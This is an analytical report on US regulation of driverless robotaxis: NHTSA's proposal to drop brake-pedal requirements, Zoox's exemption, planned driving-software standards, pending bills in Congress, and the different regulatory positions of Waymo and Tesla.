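The pedal requirement would apply only to vehicles with "manually operated driving controls", a term NHTSA defined in 2022. It means controls that let an occupant continuously steer the vehicle or manage its speed, placed where an occupant can use them. A robotaxi with conventional controls would still need a brake pedal, even if nobody ever sits in the driver's seat.

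In a vehicle without such controls, on-board systems would have to operate both brakes. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the "service brake control" would change from a pedal to the part that turns an electronic command into braking force, such as a linear actuator.

The warning light would have to be visible from every seat. NHTSA reasoned that passengers need to know about a brake fault to decide whether to use the vehicle, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Zoox's passengers sit facing each other, so all four probably couldn't see the same light. NHTSA also asked whether a phone notification or some other alert would work better. The light would not have to come on for the parking brake, because the driving system monitors it.

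Parking brakes, including those on ordinary cars, would no longer have to work by friction, so a manufacturer could use a mechanical lock in the drivetrain instead. The brake would still have to stay engaged by purely mechanical means, so that a loss of power could not release it.

NHTSA would keep every stopping distance as it is. These are the main limits for a stop from 100 kilometres per hour:

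| Condition of the vehicle | Longest permitted stop |
|---|---|
| Cold brakes | 70 metres |
| Engine off, or no power to an electric car's motor | 70 metres |
| Antilock system failed | 85 metres |
| Hot brakes, better of two stops | 89 metres |
| One brake circuit or the power assistance failed | 168 metres |

A further, higher-speed test applies only to cars that can exceed 125 kilometres per hour (about 78 miles per hour). Zoox's robotaxi has a top speed of 75 miles per hour, so it would not have to take that test under either version.

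### One test under both versions

In the cold-brake test, the testers load the car to its maximum weight and bring the brakes to between 65 and 100 degrees Celsius. The driver accelerates to just over 100 kilometres per hour, coasts, shifts into neutral and brakes at the test speed. The pedal force must be between 65 and 500 newtons. The eCFR text gives two upper limits each for the temperature and the force, and Sidley notes that the proposal would correct such misprints.

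No wheel may lock for more than a tenth of a second while the car is going faster than 15 kilometres per hour, and the car must stay in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The driver makes six stops, and the car passes if at least one is within 70 metres. The testers then repeat the test with a light load.

Under the proposed version, a robotaxi without a pedal would face the same 70-metre limit on stopping distance. Testers would apply the brakes by sending a command specified by the manufacturer. They would measure the distance from when the command is sent, whereas the current test measures it from when force is applied to the pedal. NHTSA considers the two starting points equivalent.

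A simplified calculation shows what the new starting point would include. If v is the speed in metres per second, t the delay between the command and full braking, and a the deceleration, the stopping distance is

S = vt + v²/2a

A robotaxi travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers 27.8 metres each second. If its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it at 7 metres per second squared, it travels 5.6 metres during the delay and another 55.1 metres while braking. It stops in 60.7 metres and passes. With a delay of 0.5 seconds it would need 69 metres and barely pass, and with 0.6 seconds it would fail.

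Delays in the electronics between the command and the brakes would therefore count against the vehicle, but the time the software takes to issue the command would still not count. In a passage that Sidley quotes, NHTSA acknowledged that the proposal does not cover "whether the vehicle's brakes are actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario".

### Who decides how hard the computer brakes?

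Ganesh Shete, a vehicle safety specialist, points out in Automotive Testing Technology International that the industry has not agreed on the electronic equivalent of a driver stamping on the brake pedal. The command could be a target deceleration, a requested torque or an actuator position. NHTSA would leave the choice to each manufacturer, so outside laboratories would need access to the company's private list of signals to run the test.

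This matters only a little for cold brakes, because the test is simply whether the vehicle stops within 70 metres. But NHTSA should check that the driving system can also give the test's braking command in traffic. Otherwise a company could pass with a braking level that its software never uses.

The problem is harder for hot brakes. The current test heats the brakes with 15 hard slowdowns, 45 seconds apart, and then requires two stops from 100 kilometres per hour. To show how much the brakes have weakened, the test limits the force on the pedal in the first stop. The driver may press no harder on average than in the best cold stop, and the car must still achieve about 60% of that stop's deceleration.

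A computer programmed to reach a certain deceleration will apply more pressure as the brakes fade. Shete says NHTSA has not settled whether testers should allow this. Allowing it may hide how much the brakes have weakened, but preventing it would exclude a feature that could help the vehicle stop in a real emergency. I don't think either choice would make the test worthless, since one of the two hot stops must still be within 89 metres.

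NHTSA has known about these difficulties since at least 2019, when it listed six ways to test cars without manual controls, including a pre-programmed test mode, simulation, and a stand-in vehicle with human controls (NHTSA, 2019).

### The other standards

The brake proposal was the fourth of 2026 for vehicles without manual controls, and it brought the number of standards involved to five. NHTSA published two of the earlier proposals on March 16 and one on April 1.

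The change to Standard No. 102 would add a few words to one paragraph so that these vehicles would not have to display which gear they are in. The proposal had drawn 11 comments by April 17, according to NHTSA.

The proposal on Standards No. 103 and 104 would go further, exempting the vehicles from all the rules on defrosting, defogging, wiping and washing windshields. But NHTSA warned that a company that lets dirt block its vehicle's sensors could face a safety defect case. The agency also expects manufacturers to help passengers get out safely, either by letting them see outside or by warning them of hazards. This is sensible because a passenger behind a fogged window could open the door into a cyclist's path.

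Standard No. 110 requires a tire information label on the "driver's side", which a vehicle without a driver doesn't have. NHTSA proposed the left side instead. "Left" is still somewhat ambiguous in a vehicle that runs in both directions, but manufacturers could ask NHTSA to approve another location, according to National Law Review.

On July 30, NHTSA said it also intended to update the standards on controls and displays (No. 101), lighting (No. 108), mirrors and rearview displays (No. 111), electronic stability control (No. 126), and sun visors and warning labels (Nos. 201 and 208). It had not published proposed wording for any of them. The lighting change had been on the government's regulatory agenda since spring 2025, according to Sidley.

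### Which of Zoox's exemptions would become unnecessary

Zoox's exemption does not cover Standards No. 101, 102, 110 or 126, so changing those would help other designs more than Zoox's. The table compares the eight standards the exemption does cover with NHTSA's plans as they stood after the comment period on the brake-pedal proposal closed in August.

| Standard in Zoox's exemption | Planned change | Stage | Would new Zoox vehicles still need an exemption? |
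|---|---|---|---|
| No. 103, defrosting and defogging | Standard would not apply without manual controls | Proposed March 16; comments closed April 15 | No |
| No. 104, wiping and washing | Standard would not apply without manual controls | Proposed March 16; comments closed April 15 | No |
| No. 108, lamps and reflectors | Lighting update | Announced, no text | Depends on the wording |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirror and display update | Announced, no text | Probably not, if the mirror rule goes |
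| No. 135, brakes | No pedal without manual controls | Proposed June 26; comments closed August 26 | Probably not, if the vehicle meets the new warning-light rule |
| No. 201, interior impact | Sun visor update | Announced, no text | Probably not, if visors are the only problem |
| No. 205, glazing | None on NHTSA's July list | No proposal announced | Yes, unless Zoox changes the glass |
| No. 208, crash protection | Warning label update | Announced, no text | Probably not, if labels are the only problem |

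NHTSA said that once the changes are complete, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". That looks too optimistic for Zoox's present design. The Safety Act bans a vehicle that fails any applicable standard, so Zoox could still need an exemption for its glass alone. Zoox may be able to fit different glass, or NHTSA may add the glass standard, No. 205, to its list. The agency has said several more rule changes are under way.

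The changes may also come too late for Zoox. NHTSA proposed its crash-protection changes for driverless vehicles in 2020 and finished them in March 2022. If the wiper proposal also took two years, NHTSA would publish the final rule in March 2028. The rule would apply only to vehicles made at least 180 days later, in September 2028, after Zoox's exemption ends. The proposals without published wording would probably take longer. NHTSA may work faster this time, but Zoox would be unwise to assume it can avoid applying for a renewal.

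### Why a rule change goes further than an exemption

An exemption excuses one company's vehicle from a standard, while an amendment changes the standard for everyone. Once the relevant amendments took effect, any manufacturer could certify a car without manual controls and build as many as it could sell, without applying to NHTSA or being limited to 2,500 a year. Zoox could use the full capacity of its factory, and Tesla or a new company with no record on the road would have the same freedom.

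An amendment also has no expiry date, which matters to a company that has to pay for a factory. A later administration could reverse an amendment only by proposing another rule, taking comments and defending its reasons. Letting an exemption lapse would take much less effort.

When NHTSA considers an exemption, it looks at one company's vehicle and can ask about the software. For a standard, it has to show that the requirement meets a need for safety, is practicable and is objective. To drop the wiper rule, it only has to explain why no vehicle of this type needs wipers, without looking at how any of them drives.

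The biggest practical change would be the end of the exemption's conditions. New Zoox vehicles that met the amended standards would need no operational authorization, which NHTSA could otherwise use to limit where they drive. Like Waymo's conventional cars, they would still be subject to the general crash-reporting order and NHTSA's power over defects. This would treat the companies equally, but NHTSA would lose much of its routine information about lane departures and software changes just as fleets grew.

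On the day it published the brake proposal, NHTSA withdrew another proposal, AV STEP, that might have filled part of this gap. AV STEP would have been a voluntary programme in which companies reported on their operations and disclosed information to the public in exchange for possible exemptions. Crowell & Moring report that NHTSA expected few companies to join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory. The rule changes would have made a voluntary programme even less attractive, because companies would no longer need the exemptions it offered.

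### Does removing the pedal remove a fallback?

NHTSA argues that a brake pedal is useless in a car that only a computer drives, and possibly dangerous, because a passenger could press it and interfere with the driving system. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, called such requirements "pointless barriers to innovative designs" in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) summarizes nearly forty comments to NHTSA, and outdated rules on manual controls were among the topics they raised.

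Critics worry about what happens when the software makes a mistake. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* objects that the proposal relies on the software to stop the car and may leave passengers unable to stop it themselves. NHTSA wrote in a footnote that it "is taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to stop the vehicle. The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash Innovation by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* criticizes this as a missed chance to address a foreseeable problem. For now, NHTSA plans to rely on its authority over defects and to address the question later in standards for driving software.

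The most detailed objection comes from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the officials who license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law in the United States and Canada. AAMVA argues in *Comments on Modernization of FMVSS No 135 To Accommodate ADS Equipped Vehicles* (2026) that police and firefighters have long used manual controls to handle vehicles in emergencies, especially vehicles that no longer work. It asks NHTSA to keep manual brakes for emergency use, and to postpone the amendment until the agency has settled how a passenger's stop control would work alongside the on-board system.

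How much a brake pedal would help depends on what has failed. If part of the braking system breaks, the rest must still be able to stop the car, with or without a pedal. In many ordinary cars, a driver can also make up for lost power assistance by pressing the pedal harder. A car without a pedal needs a built-in backup for that failure.

If the software fails to detect a danger, a passenger with a pedal might stop the car in time. But the passenger would have to be watching the road, and half of Zoox's passengers ride facing backwards. The pedal would also let a frightened or drunk passenger brake hard in fast traffic. A button that signals the vehicle to pull over seems safer on most trips, and it probably wouldn't count as a manual driving control, because nobody can use it to drive.

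The button would be useless, however, if the computer that has to respond to it had stopped working, and the critics are right that this is a gap. Every stopping test begins with a command to brake. In an ordinary car, the driver can give that command even if all the driving software has crashed, but in a car without a pedal, it has to come from a machine. The proposal requires that machine to be on board, but neither Sidley nor Crowell & Moring mentions a requirement for a second, independent one. NHTSA could close the gap by requiring the vehicle to brake automatically if its main computer fails, and by testing that it does.

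A remote operator could provide some further protection. The passage of the proposal that AAMVA quotes rules out only systems in which the brake signal "can only be sent from outside the vehicle", so a company could apparently keep a remote stop command as an extra. Shete, however, describes the proposal as ruling out all remote brake commands. AAMVA accepts a remote command as an extra but wants remote operators to hold suitable driving credentials.

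The parking brake may matter more to emergency crews than the pedal. A brake that holds mechanically stays on when the power fails, which is useful on a hill but awkward for a firefighter who needs to push the robotaxi out of the way. A standard release that crews could reach from outside would solve this better than a pedal in the cabin. AAMVA is right that NHTSA should settle such details, but NHTSA could settle most of them by adding to the proposal rather than by requiring a pedal.

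The Transportation Trades Department, a coalition of transport unions, asks NHTSA in its *NHTSA FMVSS 135 TTD Comments* (2026) to withdraw the proposal and first set enforceable standards for automated vehicles. It cites NHTSA's July letter to developers, which described vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to recognize flares and traffic cones. It adds that road workers and line crews also depend on vehicles behaving predictably around them.

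A brake pedal would have helped little in most of these incidents, since a firefighter outside a moving robotaxi can't reach it. The letter is therefore a weak argument for keeping the pedal, but a better one about when to drop the requirement. If NHTSA removes the pedal rule before it has a standard for driving software, it will give up its supervision of companies like Zoox with nothing comparable to replace it. NHTSA could avoid this without making anyone install a pedal by finishing the brake amendment now and delaying its effective date until the driving standard is ready. But that would keep Zoox under its cap for longer, while companies with conventional robotaxis continued to expand without one.

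## Federal standards for driving software, and bills in Congress

NHTSA has begun work on a federal standard for driving software, but Zoox's exemption may well expire before the standard is ready. The agency announced the rulemaking on March 10, 2026, at a public meeting where its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, held a discussion with the chief executives of Aurora, Waymo and Zoox. NHTSA expects the work to produce one or more new safety standards. Morrison said officials aim to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The term ends in January 2029, almost six months after the exemption expires.

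### Turning good driving into a test

NHTSA plans to ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" an automated vehicle should have, and to develop tests for them. These could include handling construction zones and school buses. According to Claims Journal, Waymo's cars have recently driven through construction zones at speed and have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

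Such tests are hard to write because the Safety Act requires standards to use objective terms. Morrison said a manufacturer should "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Manufacturers must certify their own vehicles before NHTSA tests anything, so under a vague requirement they could not be sure that their vehicles comply.

A federal appeals court enforced the rule in 1972, in Chrysler v. Department of Transportation, when it sent back part of an airbag standard because NHTSA had specified the crash-test dummy too loosely. The court said a test must be able to give identical results under identical conditions and must rely on instruments rather than human opinion.

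A stopping distance easily meets that description, and some driving tasks would too. For example, a test could require the vehicle to stop a set distance from a school bus with flashing red lights and stay there until the lights go off. Merging into heavy traffic is much harder to specify because the right moment depends on what the other drivers do. A federal standard needs a number, so it can't rely on judgment as a driving examiner does.

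Even a measurable test may miss a rare fault. If a vehicle fails a particular test with probability p each time, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing n runs in a row is

P(pass) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the software overlooked a child stepping out from behind a van once in every 1,000 runs, the vehicle would still pass ten runs in a row 99% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching the fault, and they might need to repeat them for a child in dark clothes at dusk. Simulation could supply the runs cheaply, but NHTSA would then have to show that the simulation matched real driving conditions.

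Companies might also tune their software to a published test. NHTSA could vary the scene between runs, but a manufacturer might then not know in advance whether its vehicle would pass. A sensible compromise would be to publish a range of speeds, positions and lighting, and require the vehicle to pass anywhere within it.

The first standard will therefore probably cover a limited list of behaviours. It would still be useful, since a robotaxi that can't stop for a school bus shouldn't be on the road, but passing it would not prove that the vehicle drives well in general.

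### A2SCEND

On July 30, 2026, along with the Zoox decision, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND to gather data for the standard. Its partner is SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering society that publishes the industry's definitions of automated driving. NHTSA says the project will inform a single national standard.

A three-year project that began in the summer of 2026 would end in the summer of 2029, after the administration's deadline. NHTSA would have to write the standard from the consortium's early results or leave the last step to the next administration. NHTSA took two years to adapt the crash-protection rules, even though those already had tests.

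Meanwhile, NHTSA is updating its technical guidance for developers for the first time since 2017. The new guidance will cover encounters with emergency crews, remote assistance and what a vehicle does after a crash. Companies do not have to follow such guidance, but NHTSA can use it to tell them what it expects.

### The United Nations regulation

Other countries have chosen a method that relies less on driving tests. On June 24, 2026, the United States joined China, Japan and Europe in voting for a global technical regulation on automated driving, which was adopted together with a companion UN regulation. The draft on which NHTSA had invited comments in January would require a manufacturer to submit a valid safety case, the kind of written argument that California now requires. The manufacturer would also need a safety management system, meaning set procedures for finding and controlling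 dangers while it develops and runs the vehicle. The draft also covers the manufacturer's testing, the vehicle's interactions with its users, and monitoring after launch.

A safety case can address dangers that no track test covers, but somebody has to judge whether its argument is sound. In much of the world, a government authority does this before it approves a vehicle for sale. The United States has no such approval. If NHTSA simply required a "valid" safety case, a manufacturer could object that validity is a matter of opinion, and in 1972 the court ruled out standards that depend on opinion.

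The American vote does not bind Zoox or any other company. Under the 1998 international agreement on global technical regulations, a country that votes for a regulation must put it through its own rulemaking process and try to decide quickly. It may decide against adopting the regulation. If it has not decided after a year, it must report on its progress. The companion regulation comes under a separate 1958 agreement, which the United States has never joined.

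In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme closer to the UN model. It would have relied partly on independent assessments of how companies manage safety. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026, two days after the UN vote. The United States is now on record in favour of safety cases but has no federal programme that requires one.

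### What the crash-reporting order tells NHTSA

Until a standard exists, NHTSA learns about most automated vehicles from crashes. Before its 2021 general order on crash reporting, the agency often relied on news stories, police referrals or voluntary reports from companies. The order covers automated driving systems and also Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises.

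NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective June 16. The change dropped the reporting requirement for some types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up, and adjusted the deadlines. The order no longer requires several companies to report the same crash, or a company with nothing to report to say so every month.

From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems (about 18 a week) and 787 involving Level 2 systems. Its contacts with companies under the order contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. The agency is preparing a rule that would make the reporting requirements permanent.

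The two crash totals do not show which technology is safer. Far more cars have Level 2 systems, and a private car may not record a minor crash that a robotaxi's cameras would catch. Comparing the totals with earlier ones also does not show whether robotaxis have improved, because the 2025 changes altered which crashes count. The order does not require companies to report their mileage either.

### The bills

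Members of Congress have proposed bills that would fill some of these gaps and loosen the limits on exemptions. None appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Sponsor or committee | Main provisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, H.R. 7389 | Rep. Brett Guthrie | February version: a cap of 90,000 vehicles and exemptions of up to five years | Full committee approved it 48–1, probably without the higher cap |
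| SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390 | Rep. Bob Latta | Safety cases, mileage reports and limits on state rules | Subcommittee approved it 12–11 in February; no agreement in the full committee by June |
| BUILD America 250 Act, H.R. 8870 | House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee | Highway funding; safety cases for driverless trucks and buses | Committee approved it 62–2 in May; no vote by the full House as of early November |
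| AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | Rep. Kevin Mullin | National standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency crews | Introduced by July 2026 |

Guthrie's bill, the *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026), would have raised the annual cap from 2,500 vehicles to 90,000 in the version that a subcommittee forwarded on February 10. An exemption lasting the full five years could then have covered 450,000 vehicles, ninety times as many as Zoox's can.

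It would also have given NHTSA one year to decide a complete application, after which the application would count as approved unless the agency had explained in writing why it was incomplete. This would have prevented the delays of the past, but at some risk. General Motors applied for its Cruise Origin in February 2022, so approval by default could have come in early 2023, months before Cruise's accident in San Francisco. The section also did not specify what conditions would apply to an exemption approved by default.

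Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* reports the full committee's vote to approve the bill. The approved version probably no longer included the higher cap, because Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, found no major provisions on automated vehicles in it.

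### The SELF DRIVE Act

Latta's bill would leave the cap unchanged but make it matter much less. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar safety standards from requiring controls or equipment that serve only a human driver in a car that a computer always drives. Zoox could then certify a robotaxi without pedals, mirrors or wipers, though its glass might still need an exemption.

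In exchange, the bill would require that passengers be able to order the vehicle to stop safely and then get out. NHTSA took no position on such a control when it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement, so the bill is more protective than the agency's plan on this point.

Every manufacturer, including those whose cars have steering wheels, would also need a safety case for each version of its driving system. The safety case would have to explain how the system detects pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, obeys local traffic law and resists cyberattacks. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027, to issue the standard. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the standard would be very different from any earlier one.

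The manufacturer would certify that it had completed a safety case and give it to NHTSA if asked. The safety case would have to support the company's conclusion that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a phrase that people could interpret very differently. The weak point is that nobody in government would have to approve the safety case, or even look at it, before the cars went into service.

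The bill would replace the crash-reporting order for automated driving systems with a national database and require companies to report their mileage every quarter. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates, unless NHTSA treated the mileage as confidential. The mileage requirement would expire after five years. Companies would have at least 30 days to report a crash, while Zoox's demonstration exemption gave it one business day.

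The most contentious part of the bill would bar states from prohibiting a company, "in whole or in part," from selling its vehicles or introducing them into commerce once it had a safety case. States would keep their power over traffic law, registration, insurance, safety inspections and congestion. The bill is unclear about what would happen to a deployment permit like California's. Since NHTSA already reads "introducing into commerce" to include running a fleet, a company could argue that refusing the permit had become illegal. If that argument succeeded, California would lose its review of safety cases, and the federal system doesn't require such a review.

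In *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, Briceno (2026) reports that Latta presented the bill as a way to settle open questions about safety. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released the first draft with Latta in January, but withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill in February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that members worried about overriding the states and about insufficient data. Dingell still expected the parties to agree on a law eventually.

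### Trucks, buses and the calendar

The automated driving provisions of the BUILD America 250 Act concern commercial motor vehicles, chiefly heavy trucks and buses. They would not cover a four-seat car like Zoox's, but they might cover HOLON's automated bus.

The bill is stricter than Latta's for those vehicles. A manufacturer's safety case would have to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Peters and colleagues add that a person would have to ride along when a vehicle carried certain hazardous materials or mainly children, and that a committee would recommend how many vehicles one remote worker can safely be responsible for. Zoox's main conditions include no known limit on the number of vehicles per remote worker.

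The highway bill matters to Zoox mostly because House leaders hoped to attach the SELF DRIVE Act to it. Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz also wanted the highway legislation to include a section on automated vehicles, the Miami Herald reported. But the full House never debated the BUILD Act, and by November 6 fewer than 20 working days remained in the session (Davis, 2026, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*). Congress had extended the existing highway programmes only to December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*).

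Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control the House, and Rick Larsen, who is likely to lead its transportation committee, wants to start from the BUILD Act. The provisions on trucks may therefore return sooner than those on robotaxis. A different committee handles the robotaxi provisions, and the parties have not agreed on them.

### Should Congress raise the cap before there is a driving standard?

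The cap restricts only companies that leave out the pedals, which is unfair to them and does not address bad software in conventional cars. Representative Gus Bilirakis, the subcommittee chair, argued that automated vehicles could save lives by reducing human error (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). In *Hit the Road, Mac*, Farrah (2026), representing the industry's trade group, asked the Senate for a comprehensive federal framework in the highway bill.

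Safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before companies deploy the technology, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, told the House subcommittee that the group had "grave concerns" about how much authority the SELF DRIVE Act would take for the federal government. Unions also opposed the bill. A low cap on exempt vehicles at least limits the harm from bad software while there is no driving standard to catch it beforehand.

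The number of lives at stake depends on the vehicles' death rate, which nobody knows yet. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year and had the average American death rate, 2,500 vehicles would be involved in between one and two deaths a year, and 90,000 in about 50. If the larger fleet replaced ordinary driving, it would save about 45 lives a year if it were ten times safer than average, or cause about 50 more deaths a year if it were twice as dangerous.

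Supporters can also argue that a larger fleet would produce the evidence sooner. A company with 90,000 vehicles would drive the 273 million miles needed for a statistical comparison of deaths in about three weeks, but all those vehicles would be on the road before the results were known. A fleet of 2,500 would take a little over two years to drive as far, though it would pass two million miles, enough to start comparing injury crashes, in about six days. The present cap therefore allows a company to collect a good deal of evidence before the cap is raised, and by July 2026 Zoox had barely begun to use its allowance.

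Congress could raise the limit in steps, for instance to 10,000 vehicles once a company had published its mileage and shown a lower injury rate than human drivers on similar roads. Congress could do this without waiting for NHTSA's standard, and companies would have a reason to disclose what they now keep private. The February bill instead proposed raising the limit from 2,500 to 90,000 at once, without requiring any evidence from the first 2,500 vehicles.

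## Why Zoox came before Waymo and Tesla

Zoox was the first company in the United States to charge for driverless rides in a vehicle without manual controls, but Waymo was already charging for driverless rides in cars that had them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a paid driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, almost six years before Zoox's first fare in Las Vegas. In August 2023, California allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco.

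Tesla also had a paid robotaxi service, in Texas and Florida, before Zoox did. It used the Model Y, an SUV with the usual controls, and some of the cars had human backup drivers, as Roy (2026) explains in *Analysis-Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla’s Cybercab robotaxi service*. On September 3, 2026, 24 days after Zoox began charging, Tesla added the Cybercab without an exemption. The Cybercab is a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

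### Waymo keeps the steering wheel

Waymo began as Google's self-driving project, which built a small two-seat car meant, like Zoox's robotaxi, to run without a steering wheel or pedals. In 2017 Waymo retired these cars and switched to Chrysler minivans, saying that mass-produced vehicles would bring its technology to more people sooner.

With this approach, a carmaker builds and certifies a car that has all the required equipment, and Waymo adds sensors and computers. The Safety Act bars companies from knowingly making the required safety equipment inoperative, so Waymo has to keep it working. The finished car still meets the standards, so Waymo needs no exemption and the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year doesn't apply. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Cybercab production has started despite delays in unsupervised driving* (2026) wrongly lists Waymo among the companies that have needed such exemptions.

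Waymo can keep the controls and still carry as many passengers as Zoox's robotaxi, because a five-seat car with nobody in the driver's seat has room for four. Zoox offers more room and seats that face each other, which may matter to riders, but Waymo could build a large service without them. Keeping the controls also lets an employee drive a Waymo back to the depot if its computer fails.

By October 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles and served 15 US metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). Waymo doesn't say how many vehicles it has in each city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, and about 100 in Dallas. By that estimate, Waymo's Dallas fleet is about as large as Zoox's entire fleet was in July.

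When Waymo opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, Herger counted 13 Waymo metropolitan areas, while Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities. They probably drew the boundaries differently.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). At that rate, Waymo provides more rides in California in three weeks than the total number of people Zoox had carried by early August. Even at this scale, Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger.

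Waymo wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report based on unnamed people familiar with the plans and cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Reaching 8,000 would have meant adding about 380 vehicles a week from mid-October, so Waymo may miss the first target. But under the federal cap of 2,500 vehicles a year, a company would need more than six years to grow from 4,000 to 20,000.

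Waymo can also expand its service area without asking NHTSA. In late October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Zoox would need a modified federal authorization for a similar expansion.

Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, is an electric van from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. All riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles could use it from August, according to Washenko's *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (2026). When Waymo announced the project in 2021, it described a cabin that could come with or without driver controls, but the vans in service have a steering wheel.

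Waymo has little reason to seek an exemption soon. It is not among the companies known to have applied for a commercial one. If NHTSA finishes rewriting the standards, Waymo may be able to order vans without manual controls and never need an exemption. Until then, an exemption would subject those vans to a cap and federal operating limits that the rest of its fleet avoids.

### What Tesla says about the Cybercab

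Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the Cybercabs in Austin as compliant with all the federal standards, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the summary that opened the agency's investigation. WardsAuto reports that Tesla has not applied for an exemption.

In April, Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, said the cap of 2,500 would not apply to the Cybercab. When an analyst asked on a July earnings call whether Tesla needed any further federal rule changes, he answered "Short answer, no," according to Basenor's *Cybercab Needs No More Federal Approvals*.

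Tesla's own certification is subject to review by NHTSA, which opened audit query AQ26002 on the day the Cybercab service began. The agency estimated that the query covered 1,000 cars and said it would examine how far the certification depended on a decision that some standards don't apply. It had raised the same issue with Zoox in 2023.

A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests, to be answered under oath by September 30. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. The law sets both a daily penalty and a ceiling for a related series of violations. The $139 million is the ceiling, so it isn't directly comparable to the $24,423 a day that Zoox faced in 2022.

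Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer and got until October 30. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla's public answer was a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. Zoox had also withheld most of its detailed answers four years earlier. NHTSA had not announced a result by early December, so outsiders don't know what Tesla's legal argument is.

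### How could a car without pedals comply?

Tesla's most likely argument is that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car that only a computer drives. Lambert notes that NHTSA, in its tenth request, asks Tesla which standards it considers inapplicable for this reason. The argument is hard to reconcile with Standard No. 135, whose foot-control rule makes no exception for driverless cars.

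NHTSA wrote in 2020 that a company wanting to leave out the pedal must seek an exemption. Its June 2026 proposal to drop the requirement also suggests that the rule applies to cars without one, since the rule would hardly need amending if it already excluded them. Tesla could reply that agencies sometimes amend a rule only to clarify it. But NHTSA said in its statement on the investigation that the existing standards "remain in force" until it finishes changing them.

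Tesla may instead have attached temporary controls for the tests. According to Rivers, NHTSA asked about this, and its opening summary describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls. A technician could plug in a pedal, show that the car stops within 70 metres, and then unplug the pedal. But the standard requires a foot control as well as that stopping distance, and removing the pedal before the car carries passengers could break the rule against disabling safety equipment.

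Tesla's case would be stronger if every Cybercab carried a working pedal that someone could plug in. Standard No. 135 doesn't expressly require the foot control to be fixed to the car. Tesla would still have to persuade NHTSA, or a judge, that a pedal in a storage compartment is enough, and it would need similar arguments for the mirrors and for turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns.

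Quartz (2026) reports that Tesla has also been assembling Cybercabs with a steering wheel, alongside the driverless version. If these have pedals and mirrors too, Tesla could probably certify them without a dispute. But a driver's position would take up one of the car's two seats, a much greater loss than in a Waymo vehicle.

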